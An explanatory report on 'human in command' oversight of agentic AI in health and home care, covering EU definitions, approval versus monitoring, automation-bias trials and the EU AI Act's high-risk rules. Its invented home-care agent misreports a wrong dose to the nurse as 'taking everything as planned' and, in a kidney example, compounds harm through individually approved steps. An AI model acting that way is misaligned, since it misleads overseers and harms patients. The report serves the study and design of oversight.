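# Human-in-command oversight of agentic AI in health and assistive care

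## What "human in command" means and how it differs from "human in the loop"

Human in command is an approach to AI oversight in which people decide whether, when and within what limits an AI system acts, and keep the power to stop or overrule it, but don't approve each action. The phrase comes from European policy debates of the late 2010s. The older and better-known phrase, human in the loop, in everyday use means that a person approves what a system proposes before it takes effect.

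The difference between "human in command" and "human in the loop" hardly matters for a program that reads one X-ray and gives one answer, since a doctor can check the answer before acting on it. It matters a good deal once a system acts many times a day on a hospital ward or in someone's home. Such systems are now entering clinics and assistive care, which is help with daily living for older or disabled people, at home or in residential care, including help through devices and software.

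### Systems that act instead of answering

An agentic AI system, or agent, pursues a goal through a series of its own actions. It uses tools, such as a calendar or a pharmacy's ordering system, and adjusts its plan according to the results. The idea predates current products. In December 2018, the High-Level Expert Group on Artificial Intelligence (AI HLEG), a panel that advised the European Commission, described it in a draft of its ethics guidelines. The group used the term "operational autonomy" for a system's ability to set its own actions or plans when given a set of goals. It also used the common engineering model of a "sense-plan-act" cycle, in which the system takes in information, makes a plan, carries out a step, and begins again in a situation that its own step has partly changed.

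As a running example, suppose a home-care service runs an agent for 200 people. The agent reminds them to take their medicines, reorders their prescriptions, books visits and messages a nurse. It takes about 60 actions per person a day, which makes 12,000 actions a day, or about one every seven seconds around the clock.

When an agent acts repeatedly, an error can take effect before anyone has read the output, and it may not be visible in any single step. Suppose this invented agent records the wrong dose after someone comes home from hospital. A system that only answers questions would have shown the dose on a screen, where somebody might have caught the mistake. The agent instead uses it to set tomorrow's reminder, later works out the next prescription order from it, and then tells the nurse that the person is taking everything as planned. Each action looks normal on its own, so only someone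 who can see the whole series and compare it with the discharge letter will notice the error.

### The three definitions of 2019

The expert group presented its final guidelines on 8 April 2019. The European Commission's official page for them, *Ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI* (2019), lists seven requirements. Under "human agency and oversight", it names three approaches: human in the loop, human on the loop and human in command. Pratesi and Siebert reproduce the definitions in *Human Agency and Oversight*.

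*Human in the loop* means that a human can intervene in every decision cycle of the system. The group added that in many cases this is "neither possible nor desirable".

*Human on the loop* is the capability for human intervention during the system's design cycle, together with monitoring of its operation.

*Human in command* is the capability to oversee the system's "overall activity", including its wider economic, social, legal and ethical effects, and to decide when and how to use it in each situation. The group said this can include deciding not to use the system in a particular situation, setting levels of human discretion during its use, and ensuring that people can override its decisions.

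These definitions are looser than current usage. For "human in the loop", the group asked for the *capability* to intervene in every cycle, whereas most people use the term to mean that a person approves each action. For "human on the loop", the group placed intervention in the design phase and left only monitoring while the system runs. In common usage, the person monitoring can also intervene. The table follows common usage for both terms.

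| | Human in the loop | Human on the loop | Human in command |
|---|---|---|---|
| **What the person decides** | Whether this action goes ahead | Whether the running system needs correcting | Whether and how to use the system at all, what it may do alone, when to overrule it |
| **When** | Before the action takes effect | While the system runs | Before, during and after use |
| **How often** | At every decision cycle | When monitoring turns up a problem | At reviews, when a case reaches a limit, and whenever the person chooses |
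| **What the person can undo** | Little needs undoing, since a refused action never happens | Whatever is still reversible when the monitor notices it | A single decision, the limits themselves, or the use of the system; not effects that have already reached the patient |

The rows on frequency and undoing are inferences from what each definition requires. The expert group specified no frequencies and, apart from the override, did not address undoing.

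An override is a person's decision to disregard, change or reverse what the system has decided or done, whereas a stop halts the system's activity. How useful an override is depends on whether the action can still be reversed. In the invented home-care case, a nurse can move a wrongly booked visit and can cancel a prescription order until the pharmacy hands over the medicine, but she cannot undo the effect of a reminder that has already led someone to take a second tablet.

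### How the three models fit together

Human in command can be combined with the other two oversight models. It involves establishing "levels of human discretion", which means deciding, for each kind of action, how closely a person must be involved. People in command can therefore require approval for some actions and none for others. The Commission's summary joins the three models with "and", which is a better reading than the expert group's "or". The "or" makes it easy to misread the models as a scale from the strictest, human in the loop, to the most relaxed, human in command.

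Anderson and Fort (2022), in *Human Where?*, a critical history of these terms, similarly read the 2019 definitions as layers. A human in the loop can steer the system, a human on the loop can also watch it, and a human in command can also switch it off or decide whether anyone builds it.

The managers of the invented home-care service might let the agent send medicine reminders on its own. They might have a nurse approve every prescription order that differs from the previous one, and a coordinator monitor the visit bookings. This arrangement contains all three models. The nurse is in the loop for changed prescription orders, and the coordinator is on the loop for bookings. The managers are in command, provided they can actually change these arrangements or withdraw the agent.

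Human in command is therefore not necessarily weaker protection than human in the loop. People in command could insist on approving every action, but this is impractical at 12,000 actions a day, and few services try it. A more worrying case is a nurse who approves prescription orders all day but has no way to get a badly performing agent taken out of use. She is in the loop, but nobody is in command unless someone else has that power.

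The guidelines also state that, all other things being equal, the less oversight a human can exercise over a system, the more extensive testing and stricter governance it needs. A service that lets its agent act without human approval therefore has to do more work beforehand.

### Where the terms come from

"Human in the loop" began as a term in weapons engineering. The loop was a control loop, a mechanism that keeps correcting its own output, and engineers were trying to make missile fire-control systems precise and stable. Searching the Internet Archive and Google Scholar, Anderson and Fort found the first distinct published use in a 1958 report by the US Naval Research Laboratory, though they think engineers were already using the words informally in the 1940s.

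In a 1954 paper that Anderson and Fort treat as the source of the idea, Birmingham and Taylor modelled the human operator as another component of the circuit. Each component has a transfer function, a mathematical rule that relates its input to its output. Human operators were hard to describe this way because they adapted to make up for a badly designed machine, so an equation that described an operator at one set of controls failed at the next. Birmingham and Taylor advised giving the operator nothing more complex to do than the work of "a simple amplifier", and using a mechanical part instead wherever feasible. They treated monitoring the machine for safety as a separate job.

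The original human in the loop had no authority. By 1988 the term could also refer to a simulation with live participants, and by 1993 to a person who trains an algorithm, or to any human involvement. This history is a reason for caution when a supplier states that a product has a human in the loop, because the phrase alone does not specify what that human may refuse.

"Human in command" has a shorter history, and Anderson and Fort get part of it wrong. They write that, apart from its ordinary military use, the term "appears to have been coined or borrowed in 2019" by the expert group. In a footnote they concede several online uses from as early as 2017, but say these appeared in contexts related to the development of the group's work.

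The term "human-in-command" was in use before the European Commission appointed its expert group in 2018, the date given in the cep's *Ethics Guidelines on Artificial Intelligence*. The European Economic and Social Committee (EESC), through which employers, trade unions and other civil society organisations advise the EU's institutions, used it in a 2017 opinion on artificial intelligence. The EESC adopted the opinion on 31 May by 159 votes to 3, with 14 abstentions, and the Official Journal of the EU published it on 31 August. Even the Polish edition, *Sztuczna inteligencja* (2017), keeps "human-in-command" in English, as one does with a set term.

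The phrase more likely passed from the committee to the expert group. Catelijne Muller, a Dutch lawyer, wrote the 2017 opinion and later sat on the expert group, according to her profile on the OECD's AI policy site, *Catelijne Muller*. She could plausibly have introduced the phrase there, but this is not proof that she did. The requirement on human oversight in the group's December 2018 draft does not yet name any of the three models.

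The correction matters because the 2017 documents put first the question of whether to use AI for a task at all, which the later definition partly obscures. In the opinion, the EESC recommended an approach in which machines remain machines and people can keep control over them at all times. It also called for determining which decisions AI may and may not take, and when human intervention should be desirable or required. In the EESC's press release, *Artificial Intelligence*, Muller explained that she did not mean technical control alone. People should be in command of "if, when and how" AI enters daily life, and it was up to them whether they wanted "care to be given or medical decisions to be made by AI". Before a care service considers buttons and alerts, someone has to decide whether an agent should handle medicine reminders at all, and has to be able to change that decision later.

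Muller set a further condition that the 2019 definition left out. Agence Europe's *EESC says EU has something to say on artificial intelligence* reports her view that humans should make high-risk decisions, perhaps with a machine's help. In her view, a machine could make other decisions only if a human could explain its reasons, and this required a human "in command". The expert group covered explanation under a separate requirement, transparency. When the EESC commented on the EU's AI Act, whose Article 14 covers human oversight, it returned to the 2017 question and cited its "long advocated" approach in asking that certain decisions stay with humans.

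### A rival meaning

*Human agency and oversight* (Kopeinik, Scher and colleagues, 2023), a white paper from the testing company SGS and the Austrian research centre Know-Center, uses "human in command" for nearly the opposite arrangement. It equates the term with "human autonomy", the lowest degree of automation, in which a person takes an active part in every decision and carries a very high task load. Its examples are a calculator, where the user triggers each operation, and a translation app used for one particular text. On this scale, human in the loop involves people less, since the person takes part only in an essential share of the decisions.

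The white paper is not entirely consistent. It also describes human in command as supervising a system's operation and deployment status, which is close to the 2019 definition. Kopeinik and colleagues admit that the terminology is vague and that its various meanings usually conflict.

Confusing the two meanings could be expensive. Under the calculator meaning, the invented home-care agent could never have a human in command, because someone would have to take part in all 12,000 daily actions. Under the 2019 definition, a handful of staff could be in command of it. Anyone who sees the phrase in a contract or tender should ask which meaning the writer intended. From here on, this report uses the 2019 meaning: people oversee the system's activity as a whole, decide when and how to use it, set its limits and can overrule it.

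### Control and oversight

Laws and standards ask for "oversight" of AI, "control" of it, or both, and often treat the two as the same thing. Manheim and Homewood (2025) try to separate them in *Limits of Safe AI Deployment*, starting from the literature on company boards. That literature defines control as "the capacity to initiate, constrain, circumscribe, or terminate action" and oversight as watching what others do without acting directly.

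Applied to AI, control and oversight differ in timing and level. Control consists of operational measures, such as limits built into the software, that people take before or while the system runs to prevent failures. Oversight happens after the event, or at the level of policy and governance, to detect failures, repair the damage and create incentives to improve. It includes reviewing past decisions, letting people appeal to a human, and making someone liable for harm.

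Some oversight does aim at prevention, but Manheim and Homewood point out that this only works if there is also a way to control the system. In their example, anomaly detection, nobody watches the system continuously. A person receives an alert when something looks unusual, and the alert can help prevent a problem only if that person is able to intervene.

In the hypothetical home-care service, a rule that blocks any order above the prescribed quantity and a switch that lets the nurse halt orders immediately are both forms of control. A monthly review of the agent's logs is oversight. It may well catch the wrong dose from the earlier example, but up to a month late. The expert group's definition of human in command includes both oversight, through overseeing the "overall activity", and control, through setting limits on use. An override is control if it arrives before the action takes effect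 and oversight if it arrives after.

Manheim and Homewood acknowledge that the boundary is not always sharp. They describe an automated production line with a human quality inspector at the end. This can be treated as a single system with a human in the loop, or as an automated system that a separate inspector oversees. Management has to choose a description and document it. The same choice arises for a nurse who checks prescription orders on their way to the pharmacy. For the person at home, the main concern is whether the nurse checks the order before the medicine arrives.

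According to Manheim and Homewood, control also requires either limits that someone has clearly defined beforehand or immediate human judgment while the system runs. The invented agent acts every seven seconds, so human judgment can cover only a small fraction of what it does. Most of the control must therefore come from limits that people wrote in advance. These limits fail when circumstances change in ways those people did not foresee, so a service still needs oversight to find out when its limits no longer fit.

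### Is the term too general to be useful?

Anderson and Fort think "human in command" (HIC) is too broad to guide anyone. It potentially covers every problem that might arise with an AI system, so an engineer cannot do much with an instruction to "design this system according to HIC". Even shutting the system down, which looks simple, fails in complex settings. When an AI is deeply integrated into a factory's production line, staff cannot respond to every problem by switching it off. Anderson and Fort warn that relying on this option gives people a false sense of security. They make a similar point about safety drivers in self-driving cars. A safety driver has basic training and a red button, which would count as being in command, but they think the driver is not "really" in command.

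The human-in-command principle did not settle a later dispute within the EESC over AI at work, because both sides could invoke it. The committee adopted an opinion, by 142 votes to 103 with 14 abstentions, calling for rules that close gaps in workers' protection and ensure that humans remain in control in all human-machine interactions. The employers' group tabled a counter-opinion. The EESC reported that the group's members also appealed to the principle but argued that existing law was good enough.

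The factory example applies to care almost unchanged. In the hypothetical home-care service, switching off the agent at eight in the morning may cause 200 people to miss their medicine reminders. The service would be exercising its command, but it could make matters worse.

Anderson and Fort propose dropping these terms for ethical purposes and instead rating how far people take part in making the technology. The rating would consider whether the makers treat people as replaceable or build around their particular skills, whether people only test the technology or help design it, and how long they stay involved. The EESC had already asked in 2017 for workers to help develop the systems they work with, and it used the term "human-in-command" in the same passage. The proposal has some merit, since a nurse who helped design the agent will probably understand its mistakes sooner. But someone also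 needs to be able to halt a prescription order at night, and a high rating for participation does not give the nurse the means to do so.

The objection applies to the phrase alone, but much less to a written specification, which has to supply what the phrase leaves out. The specification states which kinds of action the agent may take alone and on what conditions, which together define its permitted scope. It sets the conditions for passing a case to a named person (escalation). It names who may override or stop the agent, at what hours and how quickly. It also describes the safe state, in which a halted system leaves the patient with no less protection than the halt makes unavoidable.

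For the invented home-care agent, "staff can switch it off" might then become "the nurse on duty can halt prescription orders for one person or all 200 within a minute, while medicine reminders continue from the last list a nurse confirmed." An inspector can check this by asking the nurse to halt the orders and timing how long it takes.

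## When approval of each action works and when it fails

A written specification for an agent has to state, for every kind of action, whether a person must approve it before it takes effect. Approval can stop a bad action before it happens, but it takes staff time and delays the action. It protects the patient only if the person approving can tell a bad action from a good one.

Approval suits decisions that are few, separate from one another and consequential, where the approver has time to think and can see the evidence. *The Doctor Will (Still) See You Now* (Aránguiz Dias, Jafari and colleagues, 2026) describes an assistant that helps clinicians program deep brain stimulation, a treatment that uses electrodes implanted in the brain. It cuts the clinician's time from fifteen minutes per patient to five, and the clinician still reviews the changes before they take effect. An error could do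 real harm, but the clinician can spare five minutes per patient.

### Google's test of approval after the consultation

*Towards physician-centered oversight of conversational diagnostic AI* (Vedadi, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) reports the most detailed test of approval for a medical agent. The test used g-AMIE, a guardrailed version of AMIE, a Google system that interviews patients by text and suggests diagnoses. g-AMIE may ask questions but may not give individual medical advice, which the paper defines as a diagnosis or treatment recommendation for that patient. A second AI agent screens every reply and rewrites any that contain such advice.

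After the conversation, g-AMIE writes a clinical note and drafts a message to the patient with a diagnosis and next steps. A physician reads these alongside the transcript, edits them, and sends the message or asks for a follow-up consultation. The physician can do this hours later and doesn't have to be present for the conversation.

The researchers tried this arrangement on 60 written cases. An actor played each case in three text chats: one with g-AMIE, one with an early-career primary care physician, and one with a nurse practitioner or physician assistant. The clinicians worked under the same ban on advice and wrote the same kind of note and message. Twenty physicians with more experience then reviewed the results without knowing who or what had produced them. Another 19 physicians rated the quality before and after the reviewers' edits.

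| | g-AMIE | Nurse practitioners and physician assistants | Early-career physicians |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Kept to the ban on advice** | 90.0% | 91.7% | 71.7% |
| **Top diagnosis correct (automated rating)** | 81.7% | 63.3% | 53.3% |
| **Reviewing physician accepted the message, edited or not** | 93.3% | 93.3% | 80% |
| **Raters judged the overall result good after review** | 68.3% | 43.3% | 35.0% |

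Reviewing a g-AMIE case took about 40% less physician time than a full text consultation in an earlier study. The overall arrangement did well, but the approval step contributed little to the diagnoses. The reviewing physicians' edits improved g-AMIE's diagnostic quality in about 4 of the 60 cases and lowered it in 13. Edits to the early-career physicians' work improved about 12 cases. Vedadi and colleagues note that the difference could partly be regression towards the mean, since work that starts out better has more room to get worse.

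The edits did help in other ways. The physicians consistently corrected details that g-AMIE had made up, and they improved its follow-up recommendations. But in 43.3% of cases, the raters thought the message to the patient had not received the right edits.

These results are not enough to conclude that review is useless. The reviewing physicians had no training in the task, and they and the raters may have had different ideas of a good note. The cases were constructed and actors played the patients, so the study could not measure how much harm approval prevents. The clinicians were also not used to working under a ban on giving advice, which makes the comparison with them unfair, as Vedadi and colleagues largely concede. Alphabet, Google's parent company, funded the work.

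Still, the result fits wider evidence that adding a person to a good system doesn't automatically improve its decisions. *AI Consilium* (2026) summarises three randomised trials in which physicians who worked with a language model did not clearly outperform the model alone.

For anyone designing oversight, the study is most useful for showing where the researchers placed approval. The physician approved one package per patient, just before the advice reached the patient, and did not approve individual chat messages. A limit set beforehand governed the conversation.

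Google and a Boston hospital used a different arrangement, human-on-the-loop oversight, when they first tried AMIE on real patients. In *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues, 2026), a physician watched each of 100 conversations live. The physician was to step in if there was immediate concern about harm to the patient or others, serious distress, potential clinical harm, or a patient request to end the session. No physician had to stop a conversation. That is reassuring, though the result is still statistically compatible with a true rate of about 3 in 100. This kind of oversight takes up a physician for the whole length of every conversation.

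### Too many actions to read

If a nurse needs 30 seconds to read and approve each of the hypothetical home-care agent's 12,000 daily actions, the service needs 100 hours of review a day. That would occupy more than twelve nurses for a full eight-hour shift every day, including weekends. It amounts to half an hour of staff time per day for each person receiving care, and the service would probably do more good by using that time for visits.

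Approving each action also causes delay. If 200 people are due a medicine reminder at 8:00 am, one nurse who takes 30 seconds to approve each reminder finishes at 9:40. A service could respond by giving one nurse the whole day's list, but she would then have 2.4 seconds per action, which is too little time to check a dose before approving it.

Hospital executives have noticed the same problem with much simpler systems. Becker's Hospital Review's *As AI identifies more at-risk patients, health systems face a capacity challenge* reports that Michael Pfeffer, chief information officer of Stanford Health Care, said on a panel that a human in the loop was not always feasible or necessary. He said physicians increasingly trust AI and won't check every summary it writes. Sri Adusumalli of Penn Medicine added that people are terrible at watching over algorithms and that "there are not enough humans"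 anyway.

### Reviewers who accept wrong advice

Adding staff would not fully solve the problem because of automation bias, the tendency to accept a system's output without enough checking. *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026) cites a 2010 review by Parasuraman and Manzey, which traced this tendency to limited attention. People are most likely to skip their own check when they already have a lot on their minds.

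*Trust or Verify?* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2025) sets out the protocol for a randomised trial of this in Pakistan, which ran from June to August 2025. All 44 physicians had completed a 20-hour course on AI that included how to evaluate its output critically. They diagnosed six written cases in 75 minutes and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. According to NEJM Clinician, about 70% did. Half the group received the recommendations unaltered, while the other half received recommendations with errors that the researchers had planted in three of the six cases.

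*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports that physicians given sound recommendations scored 84.9% on average for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 73.3% for those given flawed ones. The adjusted difference was 14.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). Physicians given sound recommendations also put the correct diagnosis first in 90.5% of cases, compared with 76.1% for the others.

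The trial had no group that worked without AI, so part of the 14-point gap may reflect the good advice that the second group didn't get rather than the bad advice that misled them. But the average includes three cases in which both groups had sound advice, so the drop on the three flawed cases was probably larger. These physicians also had twelve and a half minutes per case, 25 times as long as the nurse in the home-care example.

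An obvious remedy is to show the approver the evidence behind each proposal. *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026) reports a test of a similar approach using CORA, an AI system that answers dermatology questions and cites its sources. Forty-six physicians answered 16 questions each, first alone and then after seeing CORA's answer and citations. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. They corrected 110 wrong answers but abandoned 23 right ones.

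The cases in which physicians abandoned a correct answer matter most for approval. In 48 decisions, the physician's first answer was right and CORA's was wrong. Physicians kept their own answer in 23 of the 25 decisions where they judged that none of the citations supported CORA's answer, but in only 8 of the 23 where at least one citation seemed to support it. The numbers are small, and Chanda and colleagues did not assign supportive citations at random. But an approver who relies on evidence selected by the system is not making an independent check. In the home-care case, a nurse should be able to open the discharge letter herself instead of reading the lines the agent has picked out.

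In some studies, wrong AI advice misled experts less often. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), pathology experts abandoned a correct judgment because of wrong advice in 38 of 560 AI-supported assessments, about 7%. Time pressure did not make this more frequent, but it seemed to make the resulting errors larger. In *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026), another randomised trial, pathologists came to agree harmfully with a wrong prediction in 12 of 5,264 observations, or 0.2%.

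That figure is low in large part because the AI was accurate and displayed a wrong prediction in only 120 of those observations. If all twelve harmful cases fall among the 120, as they should by definition, the pathologists accepted about one wrong prediction in ten. The number of errors that get past an approver is the number of actions, times the share that are wrong, times the share of wrong ones the approver accepts. If the invented home-care agent gets 1% of its actions wrong and the nurses accept one in ten of those, 12 wrong actions a day still reach people at home, after 100 hours of checking.

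Better design can reduce the share of errors that gets through. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, a randomised trial from June 2026, gave 72 AI-trained physicians six cases with recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1, three of them deliberately wrong. One group also saw the model's general accuracy and, for each case, a traffic light and a score that the researchers derived from three other language models. That group scored 7.6 points higher (confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). These physicians had, in effect, a second automated check to show them where to look. A service could use the same approach to direct a nurse's attention to the few orders most likely to be wrong.

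These trials all studied single judgments about single cases, not people approving a stream of actions for weeks. Boredom would presumably make those people's judgment worse.

### Harm that no single action reveals

Even an attentive approver with plenty of time can miss harm that builds up over several actions. Suppose the invented service looks after a woman of 80 who takes two medicines for blood pressure, an ACE inhibitor and a diuretic. Adding ibuprofen can injure the kidneys, especially in an older person who drinks too little fluid. Her doctor knows this but prescribes ibuprofen for a painful knee because the course lasts only a week and a blood test on day 10 will show any kidney trouble. A nurse approves every action the agent takes.

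On day 1 the agent adds ibuprofen to the woman's reminders. This matches the prescription, so the nurse approves it.

On day 7 the woman tells the agent that her knee still hurts. The agent requests two more weeks of ibuprofen from the surgery, where a different doctor signs the order. It is the same medicine at the same dose, and the nurse approves it.

On day 9 the woman feels sick, is drinking little, and asks not to go to the clinic the next day. The agent moves her blood test to day 24. The nurse approves that too, because she asked for the change and the clinic has a free slot.

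The agent keeps reminding her to take all three medicines and correctly tells the nurse that she is taking them as planned. By day 21 she has taken a risky combination for three weeks while ill and dehydrated, and nobody has tested her kidneys. The nurse approved a reminder, a repeat order and a change of appointment, but she never approved the resulting plan. The first action was reasonable because the course was short and a test was coming, and the next two removed those conditions one at a time.

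Baum, Kiener and colleagues (2026), in *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI*, argue that more diligent review cannot fix this. Approving every action defeats the purpose of using an agent, and looking for patterns afterwards comes too late to prevent harms that become visible only once they are complete. They conclude that people must also set rules before the agent acts (see "Setting the limits of what the agent may do alone").

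Their argument is philosophical and includes no measurements, and data on the point are scarce. Aránguiz Dias and colleagues cite an analysis in which only 5% of evaluations of agentic AI covered behaviour over time. They also cite an experiment with medical systems built from several agents. Agents that rarely made things up when working alone did so at rates approaching 14% once linked, because later agents had to work from the errors of earlier ones.

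Approving actions in larger groups helps to some extent. If a nurse spends 15 minutes a week on each person's whole record, the service needs 50 hours a week, compared with 700 for approving every action. On day 14, one nurse would see the three medicines, the sickness and the postponed blood test together, but this review would still come a week after the repeat order.

### Twelve false assumptions about oversight

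Organisations often rely on approval because they assume a reviewer will catch the system's mistakes. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which monitors how EU institutions handle personal data, lists twelve flawed assumptions of this kind, with an example of each, in *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025).

| Flawed assumption | The EDPS's counterexample |
|---|---|
| **About the technology** | |
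| The system will only meet conditions its designers expected | In 2016 a Tesla on autopilot failed to detect a white truck against a bright sky |
| It will hand unusual cases to a person | Babylon's symptom checker in the UK missed signs of heart attacks |
| **About people working with it** | |
| Automation doesn't influence human judgment | Radiologists read mammograms less accurately when an AI suggested wrong results |
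| A decision isn't automated if a person supervises it | Police in Durham often followed a reoffending score that they were free to reject |
| Reviewers have the authority to decide | Advisers on the UK's 2020 exam algorithm had no power to change how the regulator applied it |
| People and machines together do better | Boeing 737 MAX pilots struggled to override a system they barely knew |
| Reviewers have the means to override | Polish job advisers lacked time and training, and some managers forbade overrides |
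| Explanations improve oversight | Clinicians chose antidepressants less accurately when a wrong recommendation came with a simple explanation |
| Oversight makes up for a faulty system | Many doctors lacked the time or understanding to challenge IBM Watson's unsafe cancer treatment advice |
| **About how people behave** | |
| Reviewers know what to do | Basque judges and police often lacked training in a risk score for partner violence |
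| They are able to do it | An Uber safety driver was watching television when the car killed a pedestrian |
| Their intentions fit the role | Australian welfare staff worked to targets that put the volume of debt notices above accuracy |

The EDPS chose these cases to illustrate failure, so they cannot show how often oversight fails. Some are also only loosely related to approving each action. The advisers on the exam algorithm, for instance, were not approving individual grades. The list is still useful because half of it concerns problems other than inattention. A nurse may see that an order is wrong and still approve it because her manager counts orders per hour or because nobody has told her that she may refuse. "Deciding who may stop, overrule or extend the agent" covers the conditions that an overseer needs.

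The EDPS also proposes a rule of thumb that where staff rely heavily on a system's recommendations, the organisation should presume that the system is deciding on its own and plan its oversight accordingly. A home-care service whose nurses approve almost every order would then ask what protects people if their approval has no effect.

### How much health care still depends on approval

Despite these weaknesses, approval remains the norm, even for products sold as agentic. Aránguiz Dias and colleagues interviewed 20 developers, implementers and clinical users in the United States between August and December 2025. Nearly all said the systems in use require ongoing human oversight, especially for diagnosis and other high-stakes decisions, and one researcher in clinical AI called current systems "0% autonomous".

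The interviewees saw agents succeed mainly in documentation, billing, scheduling and insurance authorisation requests, where errors do less immediate harm. Even there, one start-up founder warned against letting an AI write patient histories into permanent records without review, because at a large enough scale some mistakes would severely affect people's lives.

Liability may be a large part of why approval of each action persists where it catches few errors, because approval also records who is responsible. According to legal work that Aránguiz Dias and colleagues cite, US malpractice law holds physicians responsible whether they follow a harmful recommendation or ignore a helpful one. One interviewee said that surgeons may not trust a tool because they are "on the hook" for the result.

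The study is small, and the researchers found some participants through referrals. Many participants were researchers or students, and only one was a nurse practitioner, so the study cannot support the claim that fully autonomous systems do not exist in clinical care. Vedadi and colleagues mention a commercial system, Polaris, whose agents talk to patients about taking their medicines and about recovery after discharge, while another AI monitors the conversation for safety concerns. The invented home-care agent does similar work. A buyer should ask the supplier of an "agentic" product for a list of what it does without approval, because the label could describe very different products.

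### Choosing approval, monitoring or limits set beforehand

Whether a kind of action needs approval or only monitoring depends first on what happens if the action is wrong. Monitoring is enough if staff can notice and reverse a mistake before it does serious harm. They have to check often enough to catch it in time, so a daily check is too infrequent for a mistake that becomes irreversible after an hour.

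Requiring approval for each action is the better choice when a mistake could do serious harm that nobody can reverse in time, provided three conditions hold. The approver must be able to see the relevant evidence, including earlier actions that bear on the current one. She must be free to refuse. She must also have enough time to give every action the review it needs.

When an agent takes too many actions for a person to approve each one, people need to set limits beforehand. These limits work only if someone can define a wrong action in terms that software can check. If nobody can, and the possible harm is serious, the agent should not be given the task.

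For the invented home-care agent, with equally invented numbers, the result might look like this:

| Kind of action | Per day | If it is wrong | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prescription order that differs from the last one | 10 | Hard to reverse once the person has taken the medicine | Approval, at three minutes each |
| Unchanged repeat order | 40 | Staff can cancel it until the pharmacy hands over the medicine | Limits on quantity, timing and number of repeats |
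| Visit booking | 150 | Staff can usually move the visit | Monitoring by a coordinator |
| Reminders, routine messages and record entries | 11,800 | A wrong reminder can lead to a wrong dose within minutes | Limits: medicine reminders only from a list that a nurse has confirmed |

Approval now takes half an hour a day instead of 100 hours, and the nurse can spend three minutes on an order instead of 30 seconds. The table is still too coarse for cases like the kidney example. It counts moving a blood test as a visit booking, but a nurse should approve the change when the safety of a medicine depends on the test. The ibuprofen order was an unchanged repeat, and only a limit on the number of repeats would have stopped it.

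The service also needs to know whether its approvers catch errors. If a nurse has refused no orders in two months, the agent may be very good or she may have stopped reading them. The service could find out by planting a few wrong orders, as the researchers in Pakistan did with their recommendations, and intercepting any she approves before they reach the pharmacy.

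## What the EU AI Act requires

EU law sometimes restricts a care service's choice between approval, monitoring and limits set beforehand. The EU AI Act, in force since 1 August 2024, requires human oversight of the systems it treats as high-risk. Article 14 lists what the people overseeing such a system must be able to do, and Article 26 sets duties for the organisations that use one. The Act distinguishes between the provider, which develops a system or has it developed and places it on the market, and the deployer, which uses it under its own authority. In the invented home-care case, a software company is the provider and the home-care service is the deployer.

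As of October 2026, neither article applies yet, and many agents in care will never come under them. A service therefore needs to know whether its agent is high-risk before studying Article 14.

### Which care agents are high-risk

An AI system can be high-risk as a regulated product or because of its intended use. Under Article 6(1), a system is high-risk if it is a product covered by certain EU safety laws, or a safety component of one, and those laws require a third party to assess the product before sale. These laws include those on medical devices.

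Whether the Act treats a medical device as high-risk depends mostly on the device's risk class. Mondaq's *EU guidance details how technical and clinical standards converge for AI* summarises joint guidance from the EU's Medical Device Coordination Group and the AI Board, under which devices with AI in classes IIa, IIb and III are high-risk, while most class I devices are not. Devices that a hospital makes for its own use are not high-risk either, so a hospital that builds its own agent may avoid duties that a company selling the same software would have.

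OpenRegulatory's *MDCG 2025-6* (2026), a guide to the same document, adds that the AI Act does not change a device's class. The Medical Device Regulation sets the class, and its Rule 11 puts software in class IIa or higher if it supplies information for decisions about diagnosis or treatment. An agent that calculates a dose would therefore be high-risk. An agent that only repeats a dose a nurse has confirmed is probably in class I or not a medical device.

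Safety components are harder to judge. Under a 2026 amendment, a system used solely for convenience, user assistance or efficient service, with no bearing on safety, doesn't count as one. It does count if its failure would endanger someone's health. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) gives the example of a smart thermostat, whose AI is not a safety component if a fault would only make the home uncomfortable or raise the heating bill. A footnote adds that AI in thermostats and smart door locks can be a safety component, particularly where children or vulnerable people use them. An agent that controls the heating and front door of someone with dementia is a borderline case, and it would be high-risk only if the product also needed third-party assessment.

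Article 6(2) covers intended uses, which Annex III of the Act lists. Two entries in point 5 matter most for care. Point 5(a) covers systems that public authorities, or others acting for them, use to judge who is eligible for essential benefits and services, including health care. Point 5(d) covers emergency calls, the dispatch of emergency services and the triage of emergency patients. The Commission gives draft examples for both in *Essential Services*, a page of its AI Act Service Desk:

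| Intended use | Commission's draft view under point 5 |
|---|---|
| Ranking people for a limited number of home-care hours | High-risk |
| Checking who is eligible for a preventive screening and inviting them | High-risk |
| Sorting patients by priority in an emergency department | High-risk |
| Judging how urgent a chat message to a mental health crisis service is | High-risk |
| Finding people who need preventive care, with no effect on their access to it | Outside |
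| Scheduling medical appointments | Outside |
| Summarising medical reports for an official who reads the reports before deciding on benefits | Covered, but exempt as a narrow procedural task |

The emergency triage and crisis chat examples cover systems that make no clinical assessment or diagnosis. A system that makes either is probably a medical device and would come under Article 6(1) instead. Similarly, "outside" means only outside point 5.

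The Act classifies a system by what its provider intends it to do, so the classification has little to do with accumulated harm, as the appointments example shows. In the kidney case from the previous section, the agent's most dangerous step was to postpone a blood test by two weeks. This was medical appointment scheduling, but it removed the safeguard on a prescription, which nobody intended the agent to do.

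A high-risk system remains high-risk even if a nurse approves each of its actions. According to Mondaq's *EU AI Act Commission draft guidelines on classification of high-risk AI systems*, the Commission reasons that human involvement cannot change a system's purpose. Human review does count to some extent under the exemption for narrow procedural tasks, as in the example of the official who reads the reports. But there the system only prepares information, and the official makes the whole assessment.

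Suppliers often advertise agents built on general-purpose models for almost any use. In the general part of its draft, the Commission considers such a system high-risk if its materials present it as broadly applicable and do not consistently exclude high-risk uses. Excluding those uses in the terms of service is not enough if the marketing promotes them. A deployer can also take on the provider's duties by changing a system's purpose. For example, a home-care service that buys a general office assistant and uses it to rank people for visits could become legally responsible for the assistant's design.

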